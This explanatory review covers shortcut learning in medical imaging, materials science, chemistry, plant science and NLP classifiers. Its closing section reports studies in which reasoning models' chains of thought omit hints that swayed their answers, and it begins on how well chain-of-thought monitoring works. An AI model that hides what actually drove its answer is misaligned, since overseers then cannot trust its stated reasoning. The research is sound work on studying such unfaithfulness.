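where x is the X-ray and x′ is a baseline image. The method takes the gradient at a random point between the two and averages over many such points and many baselines. The baselines here were training images without COVID-19. Averaging over them makes the result depend less on any one choice, which in the hospital-tag model could hide the tag completely.

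Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted features that radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19: laterality markers (letters showing the patient's left or right side), arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The arrows appeared only in the GitHub collection, whose images people had annotated for publication. Janizek told the Allen School that a model might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many.

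The team also generated counterfactual images with a CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two sets of images. One network, G, turned X-rays without COVID-19 into images resembling the COVID-19 set, and another, F, did the reverse. Two more networks were trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and G and F were penalized when their images weren't convincing. A second penalty pushed F(G(x)) to be close to x, so that each translation could be undone and the generated image stayed similar to the original.

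The CycleGAN made the lungs cloudier when adding COVID-19 to an image and clearer when removing it, which matches what radiologists look for. It also added and removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. When the team gave the generated images to the original classifiers, the AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 for Dataset I and 0.11 for Dataset II. An AUC near zero means the classifiers nearly always assigned the altered images to the class they had been changed to resemble, so the alterations must have included most of what the classifiers relied on. But the CycleGAN changed lungs and markers together, so this result can't show how much each one mattered.

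DeGrave and colleagues manually swapped the laterality markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and recorded the model's prediction of COVID-19 in log odds, where 0 means a 50% chance. The prediction for the image without COVID-19 rose from −13.86, about one chance in a million, to −0.01. For the image with COVID-19, it fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a 99% chance. Nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size produced much smaller changes. Swapping two markers that the heatmaps had not highlighted made almost no difference, which is some evidence that the heatmaps highlighted the markers that affected the prediction.

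The heatmaps also highlighted the shoulders, which were usually at the top edge of COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. Moving the shoulders of one patient without COVID-19 into the top corners raised the network's output from −11.24 to −4.77. Its estimated probability of COVID-19 was still below 1%, so shoulder position alone would not have changed this diagnosis. These tests used a few chosen images, so they show that the features can have large effects, but not how often they determined the diagnosis.

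At least one of the published detectors, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research. DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors probably rarely or never used such models in clinical care, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Why a second hospital may not expose a shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues argue that some of the shortcuts also worked on the outside data, as the hospital tag would at a second hospital with the same tagging practice. If so, even the AUC of 0.76 overstates how well the networks recognised disease.

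A shortcut still works on a new dataset only if the network can detect the feature there and the feature still goes with the disease. The team tested the first condition by training networks to recognise a patient's sex and the projection, which is the direction of the X-ray beam. Patients who can stand usually have a PA image, with the beam passing from back to front. Portable scanners, which staff take to the bedside, usually produce AP images, with the beam passing from front to back. These networks all reached an AUC of about 0.95 or more on the dataset they had not been trained on.

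The second condition is less certain. The study's own description of its data allows a rough check.

| Feature | Dataset I: COVID-19 source | Dataset I: other source | Dataset II: COVID-19 source | Dataset II: other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP images | 26% | 40% | 58% | 5% |
| Images of women | 36% | 44% | 43% | 51% |
| Average age | 57 | 47 | 61 | 66 |

If a share p₁ of the diseased patients and p₀ of the others have some feature, a rule that looks only at that feature has an AUC of

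½ + (p₁ − p₀)/2.

In Dataset II, calling every AP image COVID-19 would score 0.77 without any information about the lungs. In Dataset I, the same rule would score about 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The second figure is approximate because about a quarter of the GitHub images did not show COVID-19. Reliance on projection would therefore have lowered the score on the other dataset. The association between age and COVID-19 also reverses between the datasets. The association with sex has the same direction in both, but a rule based on sex would score only 0.54. Posture is the best candidate for a shared shortcut, since the same difference in position appeared when the team averaged the images from each source.

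DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because about half of it disappeared on outside data and shared shortcuts accounted for some of the rest. This assumes that shortcuts caused the entire drop, but unfamiliar equipment can also make real signs harder to recognise. Nobody measured how much posture contributed, either. Even if the estimate is wrong, external validation can still miss shortcuts that both datasets share.

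They conclude that explanation should be a condition of clinical use. Another remedy is to test the network on patients who share the suspected features, such as men with AP images. That works well for sex and projection if the hospital has recorded them accurately. Hospital databases are unlikely to record how high a patient's shoulders sit in the image, so the heatmaps revealed something that a comparison of records would have missed.

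### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

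The reason was that about 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.86. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of images. Heatmaps for that network highlighted the corners of the image and the metal token that technicians place beside the patient.

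Zech and colleagues confirmed the cause by changing the mix of training images. When they made pneumonia equally common at the two hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images. Making it ten times as common at one hospital as at the other improved performance on held-out images but not in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the drop in performance alone, because the hospitals and scanners stayed the same and only the link between hospital and disease changed.

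### Hip fractures and the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found a shortcut in data from a single hospital system. The data comprised 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Before training a fracture detector, they ran the images through a network trained on everyday photographs and grouped the results. The images differed mainly by the scanner that had taken them.

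They then trained models to predict 20 things from the X-rays. The AUC was 1.00 for which model of scanner was used, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for whether the patient had a fracture. To see whether the fracture predictions depended on variables like the scanner and the order's priority, they compared patients who had fractures with increasingly similar patients who did not.

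| Patients without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also for weight relative to height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched also for hospital variables, such as scanner and priority | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing. Hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve the prediction.

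The result may be partly due to a crude model. It shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and averaged its features over the whole image, so a thin fracture line could easily have been lost. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built earlier, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. They had fewer variables to match on, so the test could have missed some shortcuts. Still, it suggests that a network relies much less on scanner cues when it can detect the fracture clearly.

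### Ink beside a mole

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the ink affected a commercial network for detecting melanoma. The study used images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink.

The network correctly cleared 84% of the harmless moles in images without ink but only 46% in images with ink, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. It caught all the melanomas in the marked images and missed one in the unmarked ones. With the ink cropped out, it cleared 97% of the harmless moles. Heatmaps also highlighted the ink, but the paired images were enough to establish its effect.

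The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922. Ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas, so most of the ranking stayed intact, but many harmless moles crossed the alarm threshold. Someone who compared only AUCs could have underestimated the harm. Pathak and colleagues list rulers, skin tone and lighting as other shortcuts in skin-lesion networks.

### Beer, beans and knees

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose a task that should be impossible. Using knee X-rays from a large American study of osteoarthritis, they trained networks to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

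A shortcut was easy to suspect even without a heatmap, because an image of a knee should not reveal whether someone drinks beer. Hill and colleagues traced the predictions to other information in the images, such as the clinic, the equipment, and the patient's sex and race, which differ between people with different diets. The predictions were better than chance, and the correlations behind them may hold among similar patients elsewhere, but they are not evidence that drinking beer visibly changes the knee. If the target were more believable, such as a new sign of early heart disease, researchers could easily mistake the same kind of correlation for a physical effect.

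### Machines that leave fingerprints

The shortcuts described so far came from differences between hospitals, patients or annotations. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) reports one that came from differences between individual machines of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. One machine had several broken sensors and produced faint rings in its images, while in another every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

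After the researchers corrected these faults as well as they could, a network could still tell which of two machines had taken a picture, with an AUC of 1.0. A network given images at several wavelengths reached 0.98 from a patch of only 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the picture.

They next trained networks to recognise peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. Each machine had imaged similar numbers of sick and healthy people among the 295 in the data, so the researchers selected subsets in which machine and disease were correlated to a chosen degree. They measured this correlation with the phi coefficient, φ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no link. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people, φ = −0.5 means that the first machine imaged three quarters of the sick people and one quarter of the healthy ones.

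Networks trained at φ = −0.5 did well when the test data had the same link between disease and machine, or a stronger one, and did steadily worse as the link weakened and reversed. The share of healthy people they correctly identified differed by 50 percentage points between the machines. Bender and colleagues report in an overview that accuracy was 87.5% with the shortcut in place and 50.0% without it. Networks trained on balanced data performed about equally well across the test sets. In the extreme case, where every sick person in the training data had been on one machine, the networks' answers depended entirely on the machine.

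The heatmaps fitted this account. As the link grew stronger, the highlighted area spread from the tissue to the space above the skin and to an arc of electronic noise. But the researchers had measured the machines' faults and created the link themselves, so the heatmaps confirmed what they already knew. The experiment shows how readily a network would use such a fingerprint, but it doesn't show that any network in clinical use does. Bender and colleagues also note that the two machines were different versions of the same model, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The same group had reported a similar problem with patients' sex in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025).

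### Features that are linked to disease for real reasons

Ink and broken sensors are unrelated to whether somebody is ill, but a portable scanner is harder to classify as a shortcut. Staff bring it to patients who are too sick to walk to the X-ray department, so an image from it is evidence of serious illness. This link comes partly from the disease and partly from how the hospital organises its work.

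In his interview with the Allen School, DeGrave similarly says that a network might judge that a patient is elderly and infer COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. He calls this shortcut "not wrong per se", but says that a doctor would expect the finding to come from the lungs. The shortcut can also fail outright, because COVID-19 patients are not older in every dataset. They were about ten years older than the other patients in his team's Dataset I but about four years younger in Dataset II.

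Whether the scanner is an acceptable cue depends partly on what the doctor already knows. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and needing a portable scanner quadruples the odds, from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If a network has used the scanner to reach that figure, and a doctor then quadruples the odds again because the patient was too ill to leave the ward, they become 16:9, or 64%. The doctor has counted the same evidence twice and can't tell this from the network's output.

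Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining their image model's prediction with facts about the patient as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but counting the same information twice can make the predicted risks much too high while barely changing the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC.

A scanner cue also adds little if the doctor wants a second opinion on the image. The priority of a scan order reflects how worried the staff already were, so a network that detects it bases its prediction partly on what they suspected. The same cue may be useful to a hospital manager forecasting how many beds the wards will need, as the asthma rule would be to an insurer, provided the hospital doesn't change who gets a portable scan.

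Measuring the network's performance on portable scans alone is more informative than a heatmap, which shows at most that the network used the look of a portable scan. If the network still separates sick patients from healthy ones, it is using something besides the scanner. If its AUC drops to 0.5, its earlier performance came entirely from recognizing the scanner, even if there are good medical reasons why scanner type correlates with illness.

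### How researchers found each shortcut

| Case | What raised suspicion | What confirmed the shortcut | Change in performance | What identified the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | separate sources for sick and healthy patients, then a drop on outside data | swapping markers and moving shoulders | AUC 0.992 to 0.76 | explanation, after external validation had shown the failure |
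| Pneumonia X-rays | a drop at a third hospital system | changing how common pneumonia was at each training hospital | AUC 0.931 to 0.815 | external validation and statistics |
| Hip fractures | images that grouped by scanner | matching patients with and without fractures | AUC 0.77 to 0.52 | statistics |
| Skin markings | dermatologists' habit of marking moles | the same moles with and without ink | harmless moles cleared: 84% to 46% | intervention test, with heatmaps in agreement |
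| Knee X-rays | a task that should be impossible | links to clinic, equipment and patient traits | AUC of 0.63 and 0.73 where 0.5 was expected | statistics |
| Photoacoustic images | measured faults in the machines | varying the link between machine and disease | accuracy 87.5% to 50.0% | statistics, with heatmaps in agreement |

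## Which shortcuts have been found in chemistry, materials and plant science?

Researchers at Case Western Reserve University trained two neural networks to measure the crystals in a titanium alloy from X-ray patterns. Both were accurate, but one relied on noise. Redad Mehdi and collaborators published the comparison in *Communications Materials* on October 19, 2026, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*. This shortcut is easier to recognise than many in medicine because physicists already know which part of the pattern should provide the answer.

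### Crystal phases and pixel noise

The alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, contains two kinds of crystal, called the alpha and beta phases, and the networks had to estimate the proportions. To measure these, researchers send X-rays of a single wavelength through a sample and record where they come out. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect the X-rays strongly only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law,

nλ = 2d sin θ,

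where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. The two phases have different spacings, so many of their reflections appear at different angles, and the relative brightness of these reflections shows how much of each phase the sample contains.

Researchers first trained two networks, IE on the everyday photographs in ImageNet and ISE on those photographs plus simulated diffraction patterns. They then fine-tuned both on the same small set of 250 real patterns. The two did about equally well in ordinary tests, but robustness tests and attention maps (a kind of heatmap) showed that IE was using background texture and pixel noise, while ISE concentrated on the Bragg reflections.

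The maps are better evidence about IE than about ISE. Reflections are the brightest and sharpest parts of a diffraction pattern, and Clark and colleagues found that several attribution methods tend to highlight bright, sharp-edged areas regardless of what the network has learned. If the attention maps had the same bias, they would highlight the reflections for almost any network, but the bias would not explain why they highlighted the background for IE. Radar Digital's article does not include how much either network's error grew in the robustness tests, so it is unclear how much the shortcut matters in practice.

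Simulated patterns probably helped because a simulation can break the link between the noise and the answer. Suppose I_α and I_β are the patterns of the pure phases, and w is the fraction of beta. A simple simulated mixture is

I = (1 − w)I_α + wI_β + noise.

If the software generates the noise independently of w, the background contains no information about w, and a network can reduce its error only by using the reflections. In real experiments, the background may change along with w. For example, heating the alloy turns alpha into beta, but it also makes the atoms vibrate more, which weakens the reflections and adds to the diffuse background. A network could estimate the beta fraction from that background during a heating experiment and then fail on samples measured at room temperature, because it would mainly be tracking temperature rather than crystal structure.

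In an earlier study of the same alloy, *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns*, Yue, Tripathi and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 3,008 real patterns that they had recorded as video during heat treatment. On 1,100 patterns from another experiment, a well-tuned network had a mean squared error of 0.00026. The square root is about 0.016, so its estimates of the beta fraction typically differed from those of conventional methods by about 1.6 percentage points. Testing on a separate experiment is better than holding out random frames of the same video, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. But if the alloy was heated in a similar way both times, a background that changed with temperature could have helped the network in both experiments.

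Training on simulated data can also cause problems. *A probabilistic deep learning approach to automate the interpretation of multi-phase diffraction* (2021) cites a network trained on simulated patterns that classified only 54% of measured ones correctly. Real peaks differ from simulated ones for many reasons, and the paper recommends imitating these differences in the training data. Yue, Mehdi and colleagues stress in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks* that, for Ti–6Al–4V, a network's performance depends heavily on accurate information about the sample. Researchers can train a network first on simulations, to steer it towards the reflections, and then on real patterns, to adapt it to the equipment, as Mehdi's team did with ISE.

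A network can use the background of an image without relying on a shortcut. *Explainable machine learning for diffraction patterns* (2023) examined networks that sort images from X-ray lasers into hits, in which the pulse struck a crystal, and misses. The heatmaps showed that a network had encoded both the Bragg peaks and the background, though it focused on the peaks where there were any. It did worse on experimental images with few visible peaks. Earlier researchers had separated hits from misses in two of the experimental datasets with thresholds of 14 and 29. If these are counts of peaks, an image with 13 peaks is a miss and one with 14 is a hit under the lower threshold, although the two may look almost the same. Some of the errors may therefore come from the labels. The heatmaps alone can't show whether the background was helping the network find faint peaks or revealing the label in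 some other way.

### Drug-binding models that can do without the protein

Many drugs work by attaching, or binding, to a protein, and whether a molecule binds depends on how well the two fit together. Chemists use computer models to rank large numbers of molecules by how likely they are to bind to a given protein, then test the most promising ones first. DUD-E, a widely used benchmark for these models, covers 102 proteins. For each protein, it lists molecules known to bind, called actives, and many that its developers presumed would not bind, called decoys.

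*Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance* (Chen, Cruz and colleagues, 2019) investigated networks that received three-dimensional images of a molecule and a protein together. Networks trained on the molecules alone did about as well. Without protein data, a model must give a molecule the same score for every protein, so its success on the benchmark cannot come from learning how molecules and proteins fit together.

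Two features of DUD-E made this possible. First, chemists often discover actives by making small changes to a molecule that already works, so many actives are closely related, and a network trained on some of them can recognise the rest. Second, the benchmark's developers matched decoys to actives on properties such as weight and charge, but chose decoys with different structures to reduce the chance that they would bind. Networks could use these structural differences to tell decoys from actives without using information about the protein.

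Equal scores show that a network doesn't need the protein to do well on DUD-E, but a network given the protein could still have learned something about binding that doesn't raise its score. *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* (2022), a review, concludes more strongly that such networks used only the molecule even when they had the structure of the whole complex. Either way, the benchmark score is not evidence that the network has learned how binding works.

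The review repeats a recommendation to train one model on the molecules alone and another on the proteins alone, and to compare both with the full model. A protein-only model can score well if some proteins in the dataset are paired mostly with molecules that bind them strongly, because it can learn which proteins those are. *Predicting or Pretending* (2020) reported this problem in PDBbind, a collection of protein–molecule structures with measured binding strengths. Networks given only the molecules, or only the proteins, did about as well as networks given both. Similarly, in the hip-fracture study, hospital variables predicted fractures without the X-ray. Researchers can run these controls without an explanation method, but they must first suspect that part of the input is unnecessary.

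The shortcut depends on both the model and its training data, so DUD-E may still be useful for testing models trained on other data. The review reports this view, and Chen's team used the benchmark this way, finding that networks trained on PDBbind did no better on it than AutoDock Vina, a conventional program that estimates binding from a molecule's position in the protein. However, training on published measurements introduces another bias. Chemists tend to publish molecules that bind strongly, so a network may be trained on few weak binders and predict them badly.

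Better decoys can remove some of the clues, but they can also introduce errors. Laboratories have not tested most decoys, so one that closely resembles an active may actually bind, which would make its label wrong. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* (2021) describes DeepCoy, a program that designs decoys with properties closer to those of the actives. To check that it had not produced more mislabelled binders, the researchers compared the decoys' structures with those of the actives. The average similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.25 for the original DUD-E decoys, and the average of the highest similarity for each protein fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The researchers also warn against judging decoys only by how poorly conventional programs score on them, because badly matched properties can raise or lower those scores.

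### Planting a binding rule

In most real datasets, nobody knows exactly which atoms make a molecule bind, so it is hard to be sure that a heatmap highlights the right ones. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, avoided this problem by inventing the binding rules themselves. They labelled a real molecule as a binder if it contained a chosen combination of chemical fragments. They then trained networks on these labels, used Integrated Gradients to score every atom, and checked whether the high scores fell on the atoms in the rule.

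Some networks classified held-out molecules perfectly and still had not learned the rule. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a molecule binds only if it contains fragments A and B, and the collection includes four kinds of molecule:

| Fragments present | Binds under the planted rule | Prediction of "A and B" | Prediction of "A and C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | yes | yes | yes |
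| A only | no | no | no |
| B only | no | no | no |
| C only | no | no | no |

The rules "A and B" and "A and C" give the same result for every molecule in the collection, including any that the researchers hold out. If a network has learned the second rule, high scores are assigned to C and none to B. A chemist who treats the scores as a guide to how binding works will try to improve the wrong part of the molecule.

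When the scores miss the planted rule, the network may have learned something else, or the attribution method may have described the network badly. McCloskey and colleagues used the suspicious scores to construct molecules that the networks misclassified. In the example, the faulty network would wrongly classify a molecule with A and C but not B as a binder. Such errors show that the network itself had learned a spurious correlation, even if the attribution method also has faults.

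They recommend a similar test for chemists who have a theory about how real molecules bind. The chemist labels existing molecules according to the theory, trains a network on those labels, and checks whether attribution recovers the theory. If it doesn't, they advise simplifying the model or adding molecules for which the competing rules give different labels. Passing the test means that a network could learn the proposed mechanism from those molecules and that attribution could reveal it. It is not evidence that the mechanism is real, because the chemist supplied the labels.

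### Diseased leaves and their backgrounds

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained networks to recognise Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet, from images of pieces of leaf on a nutrient gel. The networks did well, but their heatmaps highlighted the gel around the leaf. Plant scientists could see the mistake without knowing about neural networks, because the symptoms are on the leaf. They marked the background as irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the networks with a penalty for relying on it.

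The shortcut would matter even if all the network's diagnoses were correct, because plant scientists also want to learn how a disease changes a leaf, such as which wavelengths of light the leaf reflects before spots become visible. They can't learn this from a network that bases its diagnoses on the gel.

A test without heatmaps found a similar problem in PlantVillage, a popular collection of leaf photographs with 38 categories of crop and disease. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) trained a simple model on only eight background pixels from each photograph. The model chose the correct category 49.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guessing. The background pixels contain no leaf, so this result must come from how people took the photographs. The test measures how much the background can help. To find out how much a particular deep network uses it, a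 researcher would have to change the backgrounds and rerun the network.

### Antibiotics found with the help of an explanation

Explanations can also lead scientists to something true. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023) searched for new kinds of molecule that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes many skin and blood infections. They measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium and human cells, trained networks on the results, and used the networks to predict the effects of 12,076,365 other compounds.

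For each compound with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, the researchers searched for a rationale, a part of the molecule that the network still scores as highly active without the rest. The search algorithm repeatedly trims the molecule and keeps promising fragments. Compounds that share a rationale can then form a candidate class of antibiotics. Chemists could examine the rationales and compare them with known drugs, which a list of scores would not have allowed.

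The team tested 283 compounds on bacteria. The active ones were concentrated in the classes that the rationales had suggested. Compounds in one of these classes worked against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice.

| Step | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of 39,312 compounds | which of these compounds were active or toxic |
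| Predictions for 12,076,365 compounds | which compounds might be worth testing |
| Rationales | which parts of the molecules produced high scores from the network |
| Laboratory tests of 283 compounds | which of the chosen compounds really stopped bacteria |
| Tests in mice | whether treatment reduced real infections |

Tests in the laboratory and in mice validated the predictions. If the network had learned a spurious fragment, as some of McCloskey's networks did, its rationale could have looked just as convincing to a chemist, but the compounds would have failed against the bacteria. In Duede's terms, the explanation was part of discovery rather than justification.

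Active compounds were more common in the suggested classes, so the tests are also evidence that the rationales were useful for choosing candidates. They are weaker evidence that each rationale is the part of the molecule that kills bacteria, since a fragment can mark a family of active compounds without causing their activity. To find out whether it causes the activity, chemists would need to test versions of a compound with the fragment altered.

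## What do explanations of language models reveal and miss?

Text classifiers can rely on shortcuts as small as a single word. Many early examples come from natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote many of the hypotheses in the standard datasets, and an easy way to contradict a sentence is to put a "not" in it. Gururangan and colleagues showed in 2018 that such habits leave clues to the label. In the same year, Poliak and colleagues found that models could do well without the premise. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that models tend to predict "entailment" (that the premise implies the hypothesis) when the two sentences share many words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" share every word, but neither implies the other.

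A model's success with the hypothesis alone does not show that a model given both sentences ignores the premise, and the same caution applies to the drug-binding networks that worked without the protein. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents an automated way to find clues in a dataset and then test whether a particular model depends on them.

### How UNMASK tests a cue

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly small language models, on a large collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. UNMASK then works as follows:

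1. A larger language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences.
2. The software runs the code on the examples and keeps the patterns that occur unusually often with one label. It repeats this test on examples it had set aside.
3. For each remaining cue, it screens the trained model on examples in which the cue is present but the correct label is a different one.
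4. Another language model rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label, and the software measures how the trained model's prediction changes.

For the word "not", the third step uses pairs that contain "not" but are not contradictions. If the model relies on the word, it will wrongly answer "contradiction" more often for these pairs than for comparison pairs without it. A z-test checks whether the difference could be chance:

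z = (r₁ − r₀) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)],

where r₁ and r₀ are the shares of "contradiction" answers with and without the cue, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of pairs, and r is the share in both groups together. Suppose the model answers "contradiction" for 30 of 200 pairs with the cue and 10 of 200 without it. Then z is about 3.3, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 2,000 tries.

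Pairs with "not" may be harder in other ways, so the screen can't show that the word itself causes the errors. Rewriting the sentence without the word is a more direct test. For example, "The man is not sitting" can become "The man is standing". The code from the first step confirms that the cue is gone, and a separate language model checks that the relation between the sentences is the same. When the researchers audited 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

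UNMASK selected ten cues from 625 suggestions for MNLI. All ten passed the screen on both models, but rewriting confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table lists five of these cues.

| Cue | Label it favours | Average fall in that label's probability after rewriting | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 15.0 points | both models |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 11.1 points | both models |
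| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 7.9 points | both models |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 6.7 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 7.4 points | neither model |

The last cue had the strongest link to its label of all ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a model may not use a strong correlation in the data. The point is sound, but this cue is a weak example. Its average fall was about as large as that for negation words, and it appeared in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm that the model uses it.

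Film reviews offer a better check. Words such as "superb" and "stupid" correlate strongly with a review's rating, and UNMASK selected them as candidates. Rewriting the reviews to remove these words but keep the sentiment changed BERT's predictions by less than one percentage point on average. The test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could be applied to. A model that judges sentiment from the whole review should behave this way.

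Ravuru and Srivastava also tested models that detect toxic online comments. UNMASK used no demographic labels, yet six of the ten cues it found contained names of religious, racial or other groups. When the researchers retrained BERT's last layer on examples balanced by these cues, its accuracy on the group it handled worst rose from 59% to 72%. Earlier researchers had reached 70% using hand-labelled groups.

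However, the cue with the largest effect on toxicity was insults such as "idiot", which are a real sign of a toxic comment. As with SpRAy's clusters, a person still has to judge whether relying on the cue is a mistake. UNMASK also removes overlapping cues together, so the effect it measures for each cue is an upper limit. It cannot find shortcuts that can't be written as a line of code, such as a topic or a style.

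### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Larger language models can explain their answers in words. Many write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. The model generates this reasoning as it generates any other text. The reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer.

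In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave the first demonstration that models' explanations can leave out what influenced their answers. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert had supposedly suggested. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and other researchers at Anthropic tested reasoning models in a similar way, by putting hints into multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

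Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Some hints were a user's opinion, and others were an answer hidden in the question's metadata or grading code. Acknowledgment of the hint ranged from 39.7% of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

These rates depend heavily on the method used to judge the text. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways: by searching for set phrases, by combining that search with a panel of three language models for cases without such a phrase, and by asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

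| Model | Set phrases | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first when the panel judges and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 does. The judges disagreed most about hints that gave a user's opinion, where the overall acknowledgment rate was 97.3% with the panel and 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. A chain of thought can politely mention the user's opinion and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. This counts as acknowledging the hint only if a mention is enough. DeepSeek-R1's rates of 39% in 2025 and 74.8% in 2026 therefore don't show that it became more open about using hints.

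People who see only the final answer learn even less. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers that followed. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the answers may also omit it because they are much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

All the hints in Young's comparison of judges pointed to a wrong answer, but shortcuts usually lead to right answers, at least on familiar data. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, written reasoning reveals least about the cues that make a model look accurate.

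If a model often leaves out hints it used, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is weak evidence that the model ignored it. Suppose a hint affects half of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint it did not use. If the model mentions 25% of the hints it uses, a chain of thought that omits the hint lowers the chance that it affected the answer from 50% to just 43%. If the model mentions 89.9% of them, the chance falls to 9%. Relying on a missing mention therefore requires knowing how often that model mentions that kind of hint when it uses it.

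### Hints that take work to use

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with hints of differing difficulty. A simple hint states an answer, while a complex one requires a calculation. In one example, the letters are numbered from A = 0, and the hint gives the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

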